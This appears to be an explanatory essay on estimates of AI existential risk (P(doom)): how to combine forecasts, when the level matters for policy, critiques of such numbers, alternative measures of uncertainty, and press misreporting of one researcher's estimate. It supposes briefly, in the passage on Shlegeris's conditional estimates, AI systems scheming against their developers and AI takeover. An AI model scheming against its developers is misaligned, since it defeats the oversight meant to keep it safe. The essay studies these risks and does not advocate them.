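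Another reader defended log-odds with a lottery example. Nine people say a ticket has a 1 in 100 million chance of winning, and the tenth says 1 in 10. The ordinary average is about 1 in 100, which makes a cheap ticket seem worth buying. A third reader's example shows that the outlier is sometimes the only person who has checked. Ten people estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine give tiny odds based on the sequence's length, while the tenth looks it up and finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19.

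A fourth reader simulated experts who looked at the same unfolding evidence at different times. Averaging their log-odds worked better than averaging their probabilities, because the most extreme forecasts tended to come from experts who had looked later and knew more. The reader added that averaging log-odds had also done better on resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, but nobody can run that test on forecasts of extinction.

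If experts have independent evidence, both kinds of average can be wrong. Suppose two people start at 50 percent, each finds separate evidence against a claim, and both end at 25 percent. Each person's evidence is 3 to 1 against the claim, which multiplies to 9 to 1, so the combined answer should be 10 percent. If both had instead started at 10 percent and risen to 25, the combined answer should be 50 percent. AI experts mostly know the same arguments, so combining their evidence this way would count much of it more than once.

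For the skeptics and the concerned group, the choice of average again depends on whether their estimates represent two possible worlds or two opinions about the same one. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates preferred to say that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3 percent, which is true of his simulated forecasts whichever average one uses.

### Which decisions depend on the number

Some people think that once the risk reaches 1 percent, its exact size hardly matters. *Precise P(doom) isn’t very important for prioritization or strategy* argues that even a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe from AI this century would make AI the most important existential risk, because nuclear war, pandemics and other risks seem less likely to cause one. It favors funding much the same projects at 1 percent as at 99 percent. A reader of Hanania thought that extinction risks of 2 and 17 percent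 called for very similar policies.

Even Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* accepts that a 10 percent risk over a few decades would make AI a top priority.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that a modest probability is enough to demand attention when the stakes are very high. It compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned of a disaster even though they had no large trials from which to calculate its probability. One objection is that anyone could then demand action by claiming a tiny chance of an enormous disaster, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. The paper answers that the claimed probabilities for AI are far from tiny, which is true of most of them but not of LeCun's.

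Attention takes fewer resources than many of the measures people propose. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* warns that almost any sacrifice looks tolerable when weighed against human extinction. A commenter on the post about precise P(doom), who works on setting priorities, would gladly take reliable values "over billions of dollars for risk reduction", arguing that they affect budgets and can even determine whether a measure does more good than harm. A government deciding whether to race a rival, for example, has to compare the risk of an accident with the risk of the rival misusing AI.

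The post's author replied that how far people can change the risk matters more, and claimed that cutting it from 10 to 1 percent or from 99 to 90 percent makes the future ten times as valuable in expectation. Only the cut from 99 to 90 percent does that, because it raises the chance of survival from 1 to 10 percent. Cutting the risk from 10 to 1 percent raises the chance of survival from 90 to 99 percent, an improvement of a tenth. Both changes add 9 percentage points, so they save the same number of lives in expectation.

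Three hypothetical measures illustrate when the starting level of risk matters. The first halves the risk from AI and has no side effects. The second also halves it, but has a 5 percent chance of causing a different existential catastrophe, perhaps through a war over enforcement. The third is a last resort that leaves humanity with a 5 percent chance of survival, whatever the risk was before.

| Risk from AI if nothing changes | Total risk with the safe measure | With the dangerous measure | With the last resort |
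|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 5.5% | 95% |
| 10% | 5% | 9.8% | 95% |
| 90% | 45% | 47.8% | 95% |
| 99% | 49.5% | 52.0% | 95% |

The safe measure is a good idea at every level of risk. The dangerous one would be a terrible mistake at 1 percent and barely worth trying at 10, but it would greatly reduce the risk at both 90 and 99. The difference between 90 and 99 percent matters only for the last resort, which would lower the chance of survival from 10 percent to 5 if the risk is 90 percent, but raise it from 1 percent to 5 if the risk is 99.

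Two estimates lead to different choices only if the threshold for acting lies between them. For most policies that threshold is well below 90 percent, so the difference between 90 and 99 percent matters mainly for desperate measures, where a flawed argument is also most dangerous. Someone whose reasoning gives 99.9 percent would accept the last resort, but after allowing for the 10 percent chance of a flaw, they would put the risk at 92 percent and should refuse it.

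A decision about whether to delay advanced AI could change at a much lower level of risk. Roughly 60 million people die each year, about 0.7 percent of the world's population. Suppose someone counts only people alive today and expects advanced AI to end nearly all of those deaths if it goes well. A one-year delay is then worthwhile only if it lowers the extinction risk by more than about 0.7 percentage points. The delay would have to remove most of a 1 percent risk, but removing a hundredth of a 90 or 99 percent risk would be enough. People who also care about future generations would accept a delay for a much smaller reduction.

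Personal choices can depend on the level too. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) asks why anyone should pay into a pension if the risk is that high. Suppose each euro saved will be worth three in retirement. A 10 percent chance that everyone dies first lowers its expected value to €2.70, so saving still looks sensible. It would fall below one euro only if the risk were above 67 percent. IBTimes UK's *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement* reports that Soares stopped contributing to his retirement savings about ten years ago and now puts the chance of extinction within the next decade above 50 percent.

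### Gowers's calculation

The mathematician Timothy Gowers uses a calculation that doesn't require an estimate of the total risk in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), where he explains why he joined the scientific advisory panel of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. If mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent, he writes, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation, which is 0.001 times the world's population of about 8.3 billion.

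If reducing the risk by 0.1 percent means a tenth of a percentage point, the expected number of lives saved is the same whether the risk is 10, 90 or 99 percent. If it means a thousandth of the existing risk, the expected number is about 7.5 million at 90 percent but 83,000 at 1 percent.

Reducing the risk by a tenth of a percentage point is also harder at some levels of risk than at others. Mathematicians would have to raise the odds of survival by 0.4 percent if the risk were 50 percent, by 1.1 percent if it were 90 percent, and by 10 percent if it were 99 percent. If the same research raises the odds by the same small proportion at any level of risk, it saves about nine times as many lives at 90 percent as at 99 percent.

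Nobody can measure whether a research project has lowered the risk by 0.1 points, and a project that speeds up AI development could raise it by as much. Ord and his coauthors addressed a similar worry, that dropping a pencil might somehow destroy the world. They answered that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. Supporters of the institute therefore need a reason to think its work is more likely to help than to harm. Tsimerman himself thinks an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more for safety than mathematics, especially in the short term.

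Gowers joined the panel because he didn't know how worried to be and wanted more people to think seriously about the question. But he had put off studying it himself, partly because he feared what he would have to do if he arrived at a high number. He wondered whether, if he believed there was a 30 percent chance that AI would kill everyone within five years, he could look his young grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce that risk.

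## Whether one number can express this uncertainty

Gowers joined the panel without settling on a probability of extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should also make policy without one. They think the figures quoted in policy debates are guesses, and that writing a guess as a percentage makes it seem more reliable than it is. If two people announced an 80 percent chance of aliens landing within ten years, nobody would act on it without seeing their evidence.

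Narayanan and Kapoor republished the essay in October 2026 because P(doom) had become so prominent in public debate. In a new preface, they address their warning to policymakers, who may assume that a probability of AI catastrophe comes from a tested method. They say they don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead, and that they usually welcome numbers in forecasts. Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

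Their argument has four steps:

1. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that doesn't depend on beliefs reasonable people can reject.
2. A probability can provide that justification only if it comes from past cases, a trusted theory or a forecaster of proven skill.
3. AI catastrophe has none of the three.
4. Governments therefore shouldn't restrict AI development because of its probability.

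### Past cases and theories

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. Different sets of records might give answers 20 percent apart, which is good enough for setting prices. Political events are harder to forecast. No country had left the euro when people wondered whether Greece would, but forecasters could look at failed negotiations or at countries that had left other agreements. People have compared the risk from AI with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these comparisons shows whether anyone can build superintelligence or would lose control of it.

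They accept that this is a difference of degree, since no event has one correct set of comparisons. A poor comparison can still have some value. But the adversarial collaboration supports their doubts, because skeptics who started from the slow pace of change and concerned experts who started from extinct mammals reached very different estimates.

A good theory can make up for missing cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilization, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to how often large ones happen. They can also use physics and data from nuclear tests to calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky long enough to ruin the world's farming. The risk from AI depends on technical progress and politics, for which no comparable theory exists. For example, Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race has exact formulas but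 no measured values to put into them.

### Forecasters' track records

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a track record could ever reveal who is good at estimating very small risks. This matters because people sometimes trust a forecaster who can't explain a number if that forecaster has been right before. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who forecast different events with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. F always gives the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1 percent. F is better, but Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure of seeing this in the scores under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

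The numbers are so large partly because F and G forecast different events, so luck matters much more than the tiny difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under the first rule. If all the questions were about events with a true probability below 1 percent, roughly 1,000 would be enough.

Gross exaggeration is even easier to detect. Suppose someone gives a 1 percent chance to each of 300 unrelated events that really have a one in a million chance. Almost certainly none will happen, but if the 1 percent estimates were right, the chance of that would be only 5 percent (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Narayanan and Kapoor therefore overstate the problem when they call a habit of overestimating rare events "simply empirically undetectable".

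They have a stronger case when they doubt that skill at forecasting other questions carries over to AI. An excellent record of predicting elections would be no reason to believe someone who announced that aliens were about to land. The 2022 tournament also supports this doubt, since forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions was almost unrelated to how worried they were about the long run.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. Besides the selection effects among AI researchers, people who worry about existential risk may be more likely to take up forecasting. One popular scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so a forecaster who is unsure has a reason to give a higher estimate.

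That last point is weaker than it looks. As they explain in a footnote, the rule rewards forecasters for reporting the mean of the probabilities they consider possible, which can be much higher than the median. But the mean is also the right figure for deciding whether to take a bet, as the dispute over Bates's simulation showed, so forecasters who report it are not exaggerating.

### Whether a government can avoid choosing a number

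Narayanan and Kapoor don't discuss why forecasts might be too low, because they think people who want to restrict AI carry the burden of proof. A reader objected that uncertainty "cuts both ways". Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but it is hard to see how anyone could know that if the risk is impossible to estimate.

They have some sense of the size of the risk themselves. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist with a P(doom) of 15 percent, they remarked that the figure was about a thousand times too high for that label, which implies about 0.015 percent for a techno-optimist.

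A government that ignores every estimate of a risk still has to accept or refuse precautions against it, and its choices can also imply a probability that nobody has written down. If a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent a $100 billion loss, refusing it makes financial sense only if the chance of that loss is below 1 percent.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that work for many levels of risk and do some good even if the risk is negligible. This works for policies that have other benefits, but not for a long pause in AI development, which is justified only if the danger is large enough. For a decision like that, their first premise matters more than their doubts about forecasting. If people who want a pause must justify it to every reasonable citizen, an unsupported estimate of 10 percent isn't enough, and neither is an unsupported 0.01 percent if people who want to continue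 development must also justify the danger to everyone else.

### Probabilities without past frequencies

Liron Shapira went further in Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), dismissing Narayanan and Kapoor's essay as a misunderstanding of basic Bayesian thinking, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief. But Narayanan and Kapoor don't deny that a one-off event can have a probability, and they largely agree with Scott Alexander's defense of such probabilities in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. They object that the particular numbers people give for AI have too little support.

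Alexander answers the objection that nobody knows enough about AI to name a number. He asks for the chance of heads in three cases:

- a fair coin
- a coin that is biased toward an unknown side
- an unknown process whose outcomes someone has secretly sorted into "heads" and "tails"

The answer is 50 percent for both the fair coin and the unknown process, although the person answering knows a great deal about the coin and nearly nothing about the process. In Alexander's view, a probability describes how likely each outcome is, and anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports it can ask. Ordinary language works this way too. If asked whether vaccines cause autism and whether drinking monkey blood does, someone can correctly answer "no" to both questions, although scientists have carefully studied only the vaccines.

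Alexander also points to Samotsvety, a team of leading forecasters. When they give events a 17 percent chance, about 17 percent of those events happen, and an oil trader who relied on their numbers would do better than one who guessed. This is good evidence that people can put useful numbers on questions such as whether a president will face impeachment. It can't settle the dispute over AI, because nobody has such a record there. Alexander accepts that probabilities about AI are "more lightly held", but he thinks a number is still the clearest way to tell other people what one has concluded.

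Alexander says that someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50 percent. That figure depends on how the person lists the possibilities. "AI destroys the world" and "AI doesn't" get a half each, but if the second is split into "AI damages the world" and "AI does no damage", each of the three gets a third. A person who knew nothing would have no reason to prefer one list. In practice everyone knows something. He notes that most technologies haven't destroyed the world, and that AI seems more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts.

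### Yudkowsky's objection to made-up numbers

Yudkowsky dislikes P(doom), despite his pessimism about AI. He explained his general view in *When (Not) to Use Probabilities* (2008): "Numbers should come from numbers." A baseball player catches a ball by instinct, and would probably do worse by calculating the chance of its landing in each spot. Similarly, someone with only a vague feeling of uncertainty may reason better with that feeling than with a percentage invented to represent it.

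Yudkowsky's example was a conference talk about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. The speaker reasoned much as Ord and colleagues do in "Probing the Improbable", giving at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that the safety analysis was flawed and at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it was. Yudkowsky accepted that the analysis could be wrong, but objected to the two figures. He thought they made shaky reasoning look authoritative and created the illusion that another physics paper could change the conclusion, when the speaker could have used the same figures whatever physicists had published. He would rather have debated a general rule, such as banning every experiment whose safety argument might contain a mistake.

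Yudkowsky admits this leaves him inconsistent. A device with a known one in a million chance of destroying the world would alarm him much more than the collider did. Yet he didn't think he could make a million claims as uncertain as "the collider is safe" and be wrong only about once. He accepts that putting numbers on feelings can expose such contradictions, but thinks changing a number to remove the contradiction doesn't make the number more accurate.

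He later applied similar doubts to P(doom), in a thread that *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reproduces. He wrote that people with the same number can have very different reasons for it, that most have never learned to state probabilities well, and that they should also be asking how likely doom is given some action. In practice, he thought, the number serves as a "weird astrological sign". King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, calls the term "actively harmful". The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda has refused to give an interviewer his number because he wasn't confident in it and thought the question made such numbers seem more important than they are.

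Yudkowsky suggests asking people instead for the smallest policy that would be necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. The answers would distinguish Ben, Carla and Dan, who all report 90 percent. Ben could name an international agreement, Dan would want something stronger, and Carla would have to look for a policy other than coordination.

Readers also found the new question unclear. One asked whether "prevent" meant lowering the risk to 50, 10, 1 or 0 percent. Another compared the question to asking in 1920 for the minimum policy that would stop Germany from invading France for the next fifty years, when no policy could have guaranteed that.

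Shlegeris, of Redwood Research, thinks it is reasonable to ask for someone's probability of AI takeover and crazy never to give one when discussing the risk. He finds conditional probabilities the most useful, such as the risk if AI systems are scheming against their developers and a responsible company has a three-year lead. He uses them to decide whether to work on futures like Greenblatt's Plan A, with strong international cooperation, or Plan D, with a small team inside a company.

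Conditional estimates meet Yudkowsky's demand for probabilities that depend on what people do, but not his rule that numbers should come from numbers. Greenblatt's estimate of 7 percent for Plan A is as much a personal judgment as any P(doom). Still, a person's conditional estimates can be useful together even if each is wrong, because someone who overestimates the risk under every plan may still rank the plans correctly.

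Some conditions are also hard to define. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that people can estimate the risk from asteroids assuming that nobody tries to deflect one. AI without safety work is a less clear case, because companies make their systems more controllable during ordinary product development so that the systems do what customers want.

### Belief and plausibility

A policymaker could keep the probability and ask for more information alongside it. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026), a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes also asking experts how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Lohn wants to separate randomness from ignorance, which a single probability mixes together.

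He illustrates the difference with a six-sided die. Someone has seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, and knows nothing about the other three.

| Measure of a star coming up | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | 1/6 | One side out of six definitely has a star |
| Probability | 1/3 | One of the three visible sides has a star |
| Plausibility | 4/6 | Only two sides out of six definitely have no star |

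To describe an expert's view of AI in the same way, Lohn divides it into certainty that a catastrophe will happen (*C*), certainty that it won't (*N*) and ignorance (*I*), which add up to 1. For the die, [*C*, *N*, *I*] is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is *C*, plausibility is *C* + *I*, and Lohn calculates probability as

*p* = *C* / (*C* + *N*).

The concerned group's 25 percent at the start of the adversarial collaboration could then reflect very different states of mind. The last column of the table, which is not Lohn's, shows the probability if half of the ignorance counts toward catastrophe and half against.

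| [*C*, *N*, *I*] | Belief | Plausibility | Lohn's probability | Ignorance split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% | 49.9% |
| [0.25, 0, 0.75] | 25% | 100% | 100% | 62.5% |

The expert in the first row claims to know everything relevant and puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 4. The expert in the second row knows almost nothing, but has three times as much evidence against a catastrophe as for it. A policymaker might pay for research after hearing the second expert, but would gain less from it after hearing the first. In the third row, the expert has some evidence for a catastrophe and none against. Lohn suggests that people who say "25 percent" may sometimes mean this third case.

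The third row also shows a weakness in the formula. If there is even slight evidence for catastrophe and none against it, the formula gives a probability of 100 percent because it leaves out ignorance. The second expert's 25 percent also depends on leaving it out. Lohn mentions in a footnote that a Bayesian would in effect treat ignorance as an even chance, which would put that expert near 50 percent.

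He considers it an advantage that "belief" and "plausibility" are already everyday words, but their technical meanings can mislead. In Russian roulette with one bullet and six chambers, the belief and plausibility of death are both 17 percent, because the player knows exactly how the gun works. In everyday speech, nobody would call a death with those odds implausible.

The extra questions could still help to locate a disagreement. In an invented case, a skeptic with [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] has a probability of 0.1 percent, and a concerned expert with [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] has a probability of 25 percent. They have the same belief in catastrophe and differ only about the evidence against it and how much they don't know. Lohn expects that the real groups differed about the evidence on both sides, based on the arguments they gave.

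### Combining experts who disagree

Lohn also shows how to combine two experts, A and B, who are 15 and 20 percent confident in catastrophe. The result depends on whether the remaining 85 and 80 percent represent ignorance or evidence against a catastrophe. An analyst who thinks the experts are only 30 percent reliable could also multiply their numbers by 0.3 and assign the other 70 percent to ignorance. A would then have 4.5 percent for catastrophe, 25.5 percent against and 70 percent ignorance, and B would have 6, 24 and 70 percent.

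If the remainders are evidence against catastrophe, the experts' agreement on catastrophe is 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03, and their agreement on no catastrophe is 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The other 0.29 is conflict. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. Dempster's rule discards it and divides the rest by 0.71, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0]. Both rules are for experts with independent evidence. For experts who have read the same material and judged it differently, Lohn uses logarithmic pooling, which takes the geometric mean of each part and scales the results to add up to 1.

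The table gives the combined belief, followed by the plausibility where the two differ. Lohn calculates a pooled figure only for the last row, and the other pooled figures come from applying his method.

| Meaning of the remainder | Dempster's rule | Yager's rule | Logarithmic pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | 32% to 100% | 32% to 100% | 17% to 100% |
| Evidence against catastrophe | 4.2% | 3% to 32% | 17% |
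| 30 percent reliable experts | 7.8% to 58% | 7.6% to 59% | 5.2% to 75% |

The combined belief of two similar experts can therefore be anywhere from 3 to 32 percent. Bayes' rule also gives 4.2 percent if both experts started at 50 percent and independent evidence lowered their estimates. AI experts seldom have independent evidence, so pooling their estimates is usually better.

Dempster's rule can also give absurd results, as Lohn acknowledges. A famous example by the mathematician Lotfi Zadeh can be adapted to AI. Suppose one expert is 99 percent sure that AI will be harmless and 1 percent sure that it will permanently disempower people. Another is 99 percent sure of extinction and 1 percent sure of disempowerment. Disempowerment is the only outcome both experts consider possible, so Dempster's rule treats it as certain, although each expert thought it very unlikely. Yager's rule gives it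 only 0.01 percent and counts the rest as ignorance.

Lohn admits that people may answer less accurately because they have had less practice with belief and plausibility than with probability, but he cares more about making experts explain their uncertainty. His two questions are easy to ask, and a policymaker can learn from the answers without using any of the combination rules.

### Ranges of probabilities

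A simpler way to admit ignorance is to give a range, such as "between 1 and 25 percent". The post about Yudkowsky's thread recommends this for most people, because a single figure suggests more precision than they have. Some theories of probability go further and represent a person's uncertainty with a set of probabilities. *Another way of thinking about probability?* points out that a single number can be more or less expressive than a situation calls for.

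Ranges don't always lead to a decision. Suppose a star on Lohn's die would cost someone $60, and insurance against it costs $15. With a probability of 1/3, the expected loss is $20, so the insurance is worth buying. With a range from 1/6 to 4/6, the expected loss is anywhere from $10 to $40. The price of the insurance falls within that range, so the person needs another rule to decide. A cautious person could use the top of the range and buy the insurance, while someone who acts only on proven danger would use the bottom and refuse.

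For AI, that extra rule could matter more than the estimate. If the plausibility of catastrophe is 99.7 percent and the belief is 0.1 percent, planning for the worst justifies nearly any precaution, while acting only on proven danger justifies far fewer. Lohn expects that high plausibility numbers may lead to more aggressive policies. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably object that ignorance can't justify restricting people.

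New evidence doesn't always narrow a range. Someone whose range is 1 to 50 percent should move to 10 to 92 percent after seeing evidence with a likelihood ratio of 11. Someone who starts with a range of 0 to 100 percent will keep that range unless the evidence is conclusive. Multiplying ranges also widens them quickly, as it did with Carlsmith's low and high values for his premises.

### A precise number and its resilience

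*Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* (Lewis, 2020) recommends giving a precise number and stating how much it might change. The EA Forum's *Credal resilience* defines a credence as more resilient the less its holder expects it to change in response to new evidence. For example, a forecaster could give a 12 percent chance of famine in South Sudan this year and add that five more hours of research would probably move the figure by 6 points.

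Rounding the 12 percent to 10 would lower the result of every later calculation that used it by a sixth. Lewis cites evidence that rounding forecasts to one of seven values makes even mediocre forecasters less accurate. Rounding to the nearest 10 percent measurably reduces accuracy only for superforecasters, but he suspects that the effect on others is too small to detect. This evidence comes from ordinary forecasting questions. It gives little reason to care about the difference between 10 and 12 percent for AI catastrophe, when Carlsmith's estimate could vary between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood.

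Someone can expect their estimate to change, but if they expect it to rise on average, they should raise it now. Suppose someone estimates the risk at 10 percent and thinks a month of study would either halve or double that estimate. The average of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities, must still be 10 percent, so halving has to be twice as likely as doubling (2/3 × 5 + 1/3 × 20 = 10).

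In the die example, the person who faces the $60 loss could say "one third, but seeing the hidden sides could move me anywhere from one sixth to two thirds". Those limits are the belief and plausibility, but the person also has a best guess and can buy the insurance. (Lohn warns that belief and plausibility don't always work as limits on a probability, especially when experts conflict.)

Resilience can also help people decide whether to investigate before acting. Suppose each hidden side has a one in three chance of having a star. Then there is a 30 percent chance that none has one, in which case the expected loss is $10 and skipping the insurance saves $5. Looking at the hidden sides first is therefore worth up to about $1.50. If the person already knew that exactly two of the six sides had stars, the probability would still be one third, but looking would be worth nothing.

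The main weakness of resilience is that a stubborn person can have a very resilient credence without much evidence. Both groups in the adversarial collaboration could truthfully have called their estimates resilient to discussion, yet their medians were still more than 150 times apart at the end. Lewis suggests instead predicting what a better judge would conclude, for example "12 percent, but a group of superforecasters might say anything from 0 to 45". This makes people think about how others would see the evidence, though for AI they may not agree on who the better judges are.

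Stating resilience takes more words, and Lewis wouldn't bother when telling someone when he will be back from town. But for AI catastrophe, other people can check a statement of resilience sooner than they can check the probability itself. The forum author's estimate, for example, rose about fivefold between 2025 and 2026. Nobody can yet say which figure was better, but if the author had predicted in 2025 that the estimate would change by less than a factor of two within a year, readers would already know that this prediction was wrong.

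## Words, numbers and ranges: how to report an estimate

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade." Two former colleagues publicly backed him. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) printed the three posts together.

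| Author | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon | AI kills everyone | By the end of the decade | None ("could") |
| Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic | AI kills all humans | "Within the next decade" | Over 10% |
| Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team | Extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" | "In the next few years" | None ("could") |

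Only Hubinger gave a number. He named the event and the period and made clear that the opinion was his own, which is more than most people who state a P(doom) tell readers. He didn't say how he arrived at the figure or what he assumed about coordination.

### How the estimate changed in the press

CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quoted most of Hubinger's post and paraphrased it accurately. Other outlets changed details of the estimate. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* gave the right period in the article, but the summary above it gave the period as "this decade" and credited the estimate to "AI safety researchers". Shendruk's *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026) quoted the post but then restated the estimate as a chance that AI will destroy humanity "by 2030".

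On PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026), a guest changed Hubinger's "I personally think" to "We think". The host then attributed a "roughly 10 percent chance" to Coxon, as did the Canadian newspaper L'Express. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) kept Hubinger's name but dropped "more than" and added a condition.

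| Source | Whose estimate | Probability | Period or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger's post | His own | Over 10% | Within the next decade |
| CBS News | Hubinger's | More than 10% | Within the next decade |
| Los Angeles Times, summary | Several researchers' | More than 10% | This decade |
| Shendruk | Hubinger's | More than 10% | By 2030 |
| PBS News Hour, host | Coxon's | Roughly 10% | No period |
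| L'Express | Coxon's | 10% | Within 10 years |
| Maxwell | Hubinger's | 10% | Within 10 years, "without proper safeguards" |

The change of period matters most. "Within the next decade" runs to September 2036, while "this decade" ends in 2029 or 2030, depending on how one counts. If the yearly risk is constant, a 10 percent risk over the ten years implies a risk of only about 3.4 percent by the end of 2029. A reader who thought the risk was 10 percent by the end of 2029, and extended that yearly risk to September 2036, would get 27 percent.

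Hubinger probably doesn't expect the yearly risk to stay the same. He wrote in a follow-up that he was worried about superintelligence, which doesn't exist yet. Most of the danger could therefore come late in the ten years, or early if he expects superintelligence soon, so readers can't work out his estimate for 2030 from the one he gave.

The mistake is easy to make because Coxon wrote "by the end of the decade" and Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* uses both "within the decade" and "within 10 years" in its opening paragraphs.

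Attributing the number to the wrong person can also change how much weight readers give it. Coxon had just left the industry, so he had less to gain from promoting Anthropic, as the guest on PBS News Hour pointed out, while Hubinger still works at the company. "We think" could make the number sound like company policy. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* explained that it was a personal view that Anthropic hadn't officially adopted.

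But Financial Express also put quotation marks around a sentence Hubinger hadn't written, about a "greater than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans". Taken literally, that is the chance that AI becomes able to kill everyone, which is at least as high as the chance that it kills everyone. If AI has a 50 percent chance of gaining the ability, and a 20 percent chance of using it once gained, then the chance that AI "could" kill everyone is 50 percent, but the risk of extinction is 10 percent.

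Maxwell's phrase "without proper safeguards" makes an unconditional estimate conditional. Suppose the risk is 10 percent without proper safeguards, safeguards would eliminate it, and there is a 50 percent chance that companies adopt them. The unconditional risk would then be 5 percent, half of what a reader would take from Hubinger's post.

Even readers who see the exact words may understand them differently from the writer. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), people in AI labs can use "10 percent" as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology. Other people compare it with the risks they accept from planes or medicines, and almost nobody would board a plane with a one in ten chance of crashing.

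### Warning people without a number

In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) asks people who work at AI companies to stop publishing numerical estimates of existential risk from AI. He argues that journalists and the public assume a percentage from an "alignment science lead" comes from data and an established field of expertise, and that neither exists for AI extinction. He accepts that AI poses serious risks, and thinks researchers can explain how things might go wrong without making up a probability.

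Coxon and Marks wrote that AI "could" cause extinction, a claim that both LeCun, with an estimate of 0.01 percent, and Yampolskiy, with 99.9 percent, could accept. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, replaced Hubinger's figure with a "non-zero chance", which is true of nearly any disaster. Leaving out the number avoids false authority, but readers then supply their own.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, assigns official meanings to the probability words it uses. US intelligence agencies have their own scale for such words.

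| Term | Climate panel | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain (US: almost certain) | 99–100% | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not (US: roughly even chance) | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely (US: almost no chance) | 0–1% | 1–5% |

The climate panel's ranges overlap. Anything "virtually certain" is also "very likely" and "likely", so an author who writes "likely" hasn't ruled out 99 percent. On the American scale, "likely" does rule out 99 percent, because the ranges meet only at their ends. The climate panel also has a few extra terms, such as "extremely likely" for 95 percent and above.

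Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty*, tested whether readers understand the probability terms of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as the panel intends. Participants read sentences from the panel's 2007 report and wrote down the probability they thought each term meant. Their answers differed significantly from the official meanings, even when they could consult the official list.

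In 2014 Budescu and colleagues published a larger test, covering 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers interpreted the terms as closer to 50 percent than the panel intended. Someone who takes "very likely" to mean 70 percent assumes odds of about 2 to 1, when the panel means at least 9 to 1. Readers interpreted the terms more accurately when the text gave the numerical range next to each one.

*Communicating about Uncertainty in Climate Change, Part I* (Shaping Tomorrow's World) reports that the panel has since changed its guidelines, partly because of the 2009 experiment. Budescu (2016) proposed to the panel that authors give a range with every term and narrow it when the data allow. If "likely" normally meant 60 to 85 percent, an author with good data could write "Likely (65%–75%)".

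### What the official words would do to estimates of AI risk

On the climate panel's scale, Ben's 90 percent and Ana's 99 percent are both "very likely", and Ana's is also "virtually certain". On the American scale, Ben's is "very likely" and Ana's is "almost certain". The American scale has no term for Yampolskiy's 99.9 percent.

The words are less useful at low probabilities, where many estimates of extinction risk fall. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate for extinction from AI was 0.38 percent among superforecasters and 3 percent among AI experts. An analyst using the nearest American term would write "almost no chance" for both, which would hide the eightfold difference.

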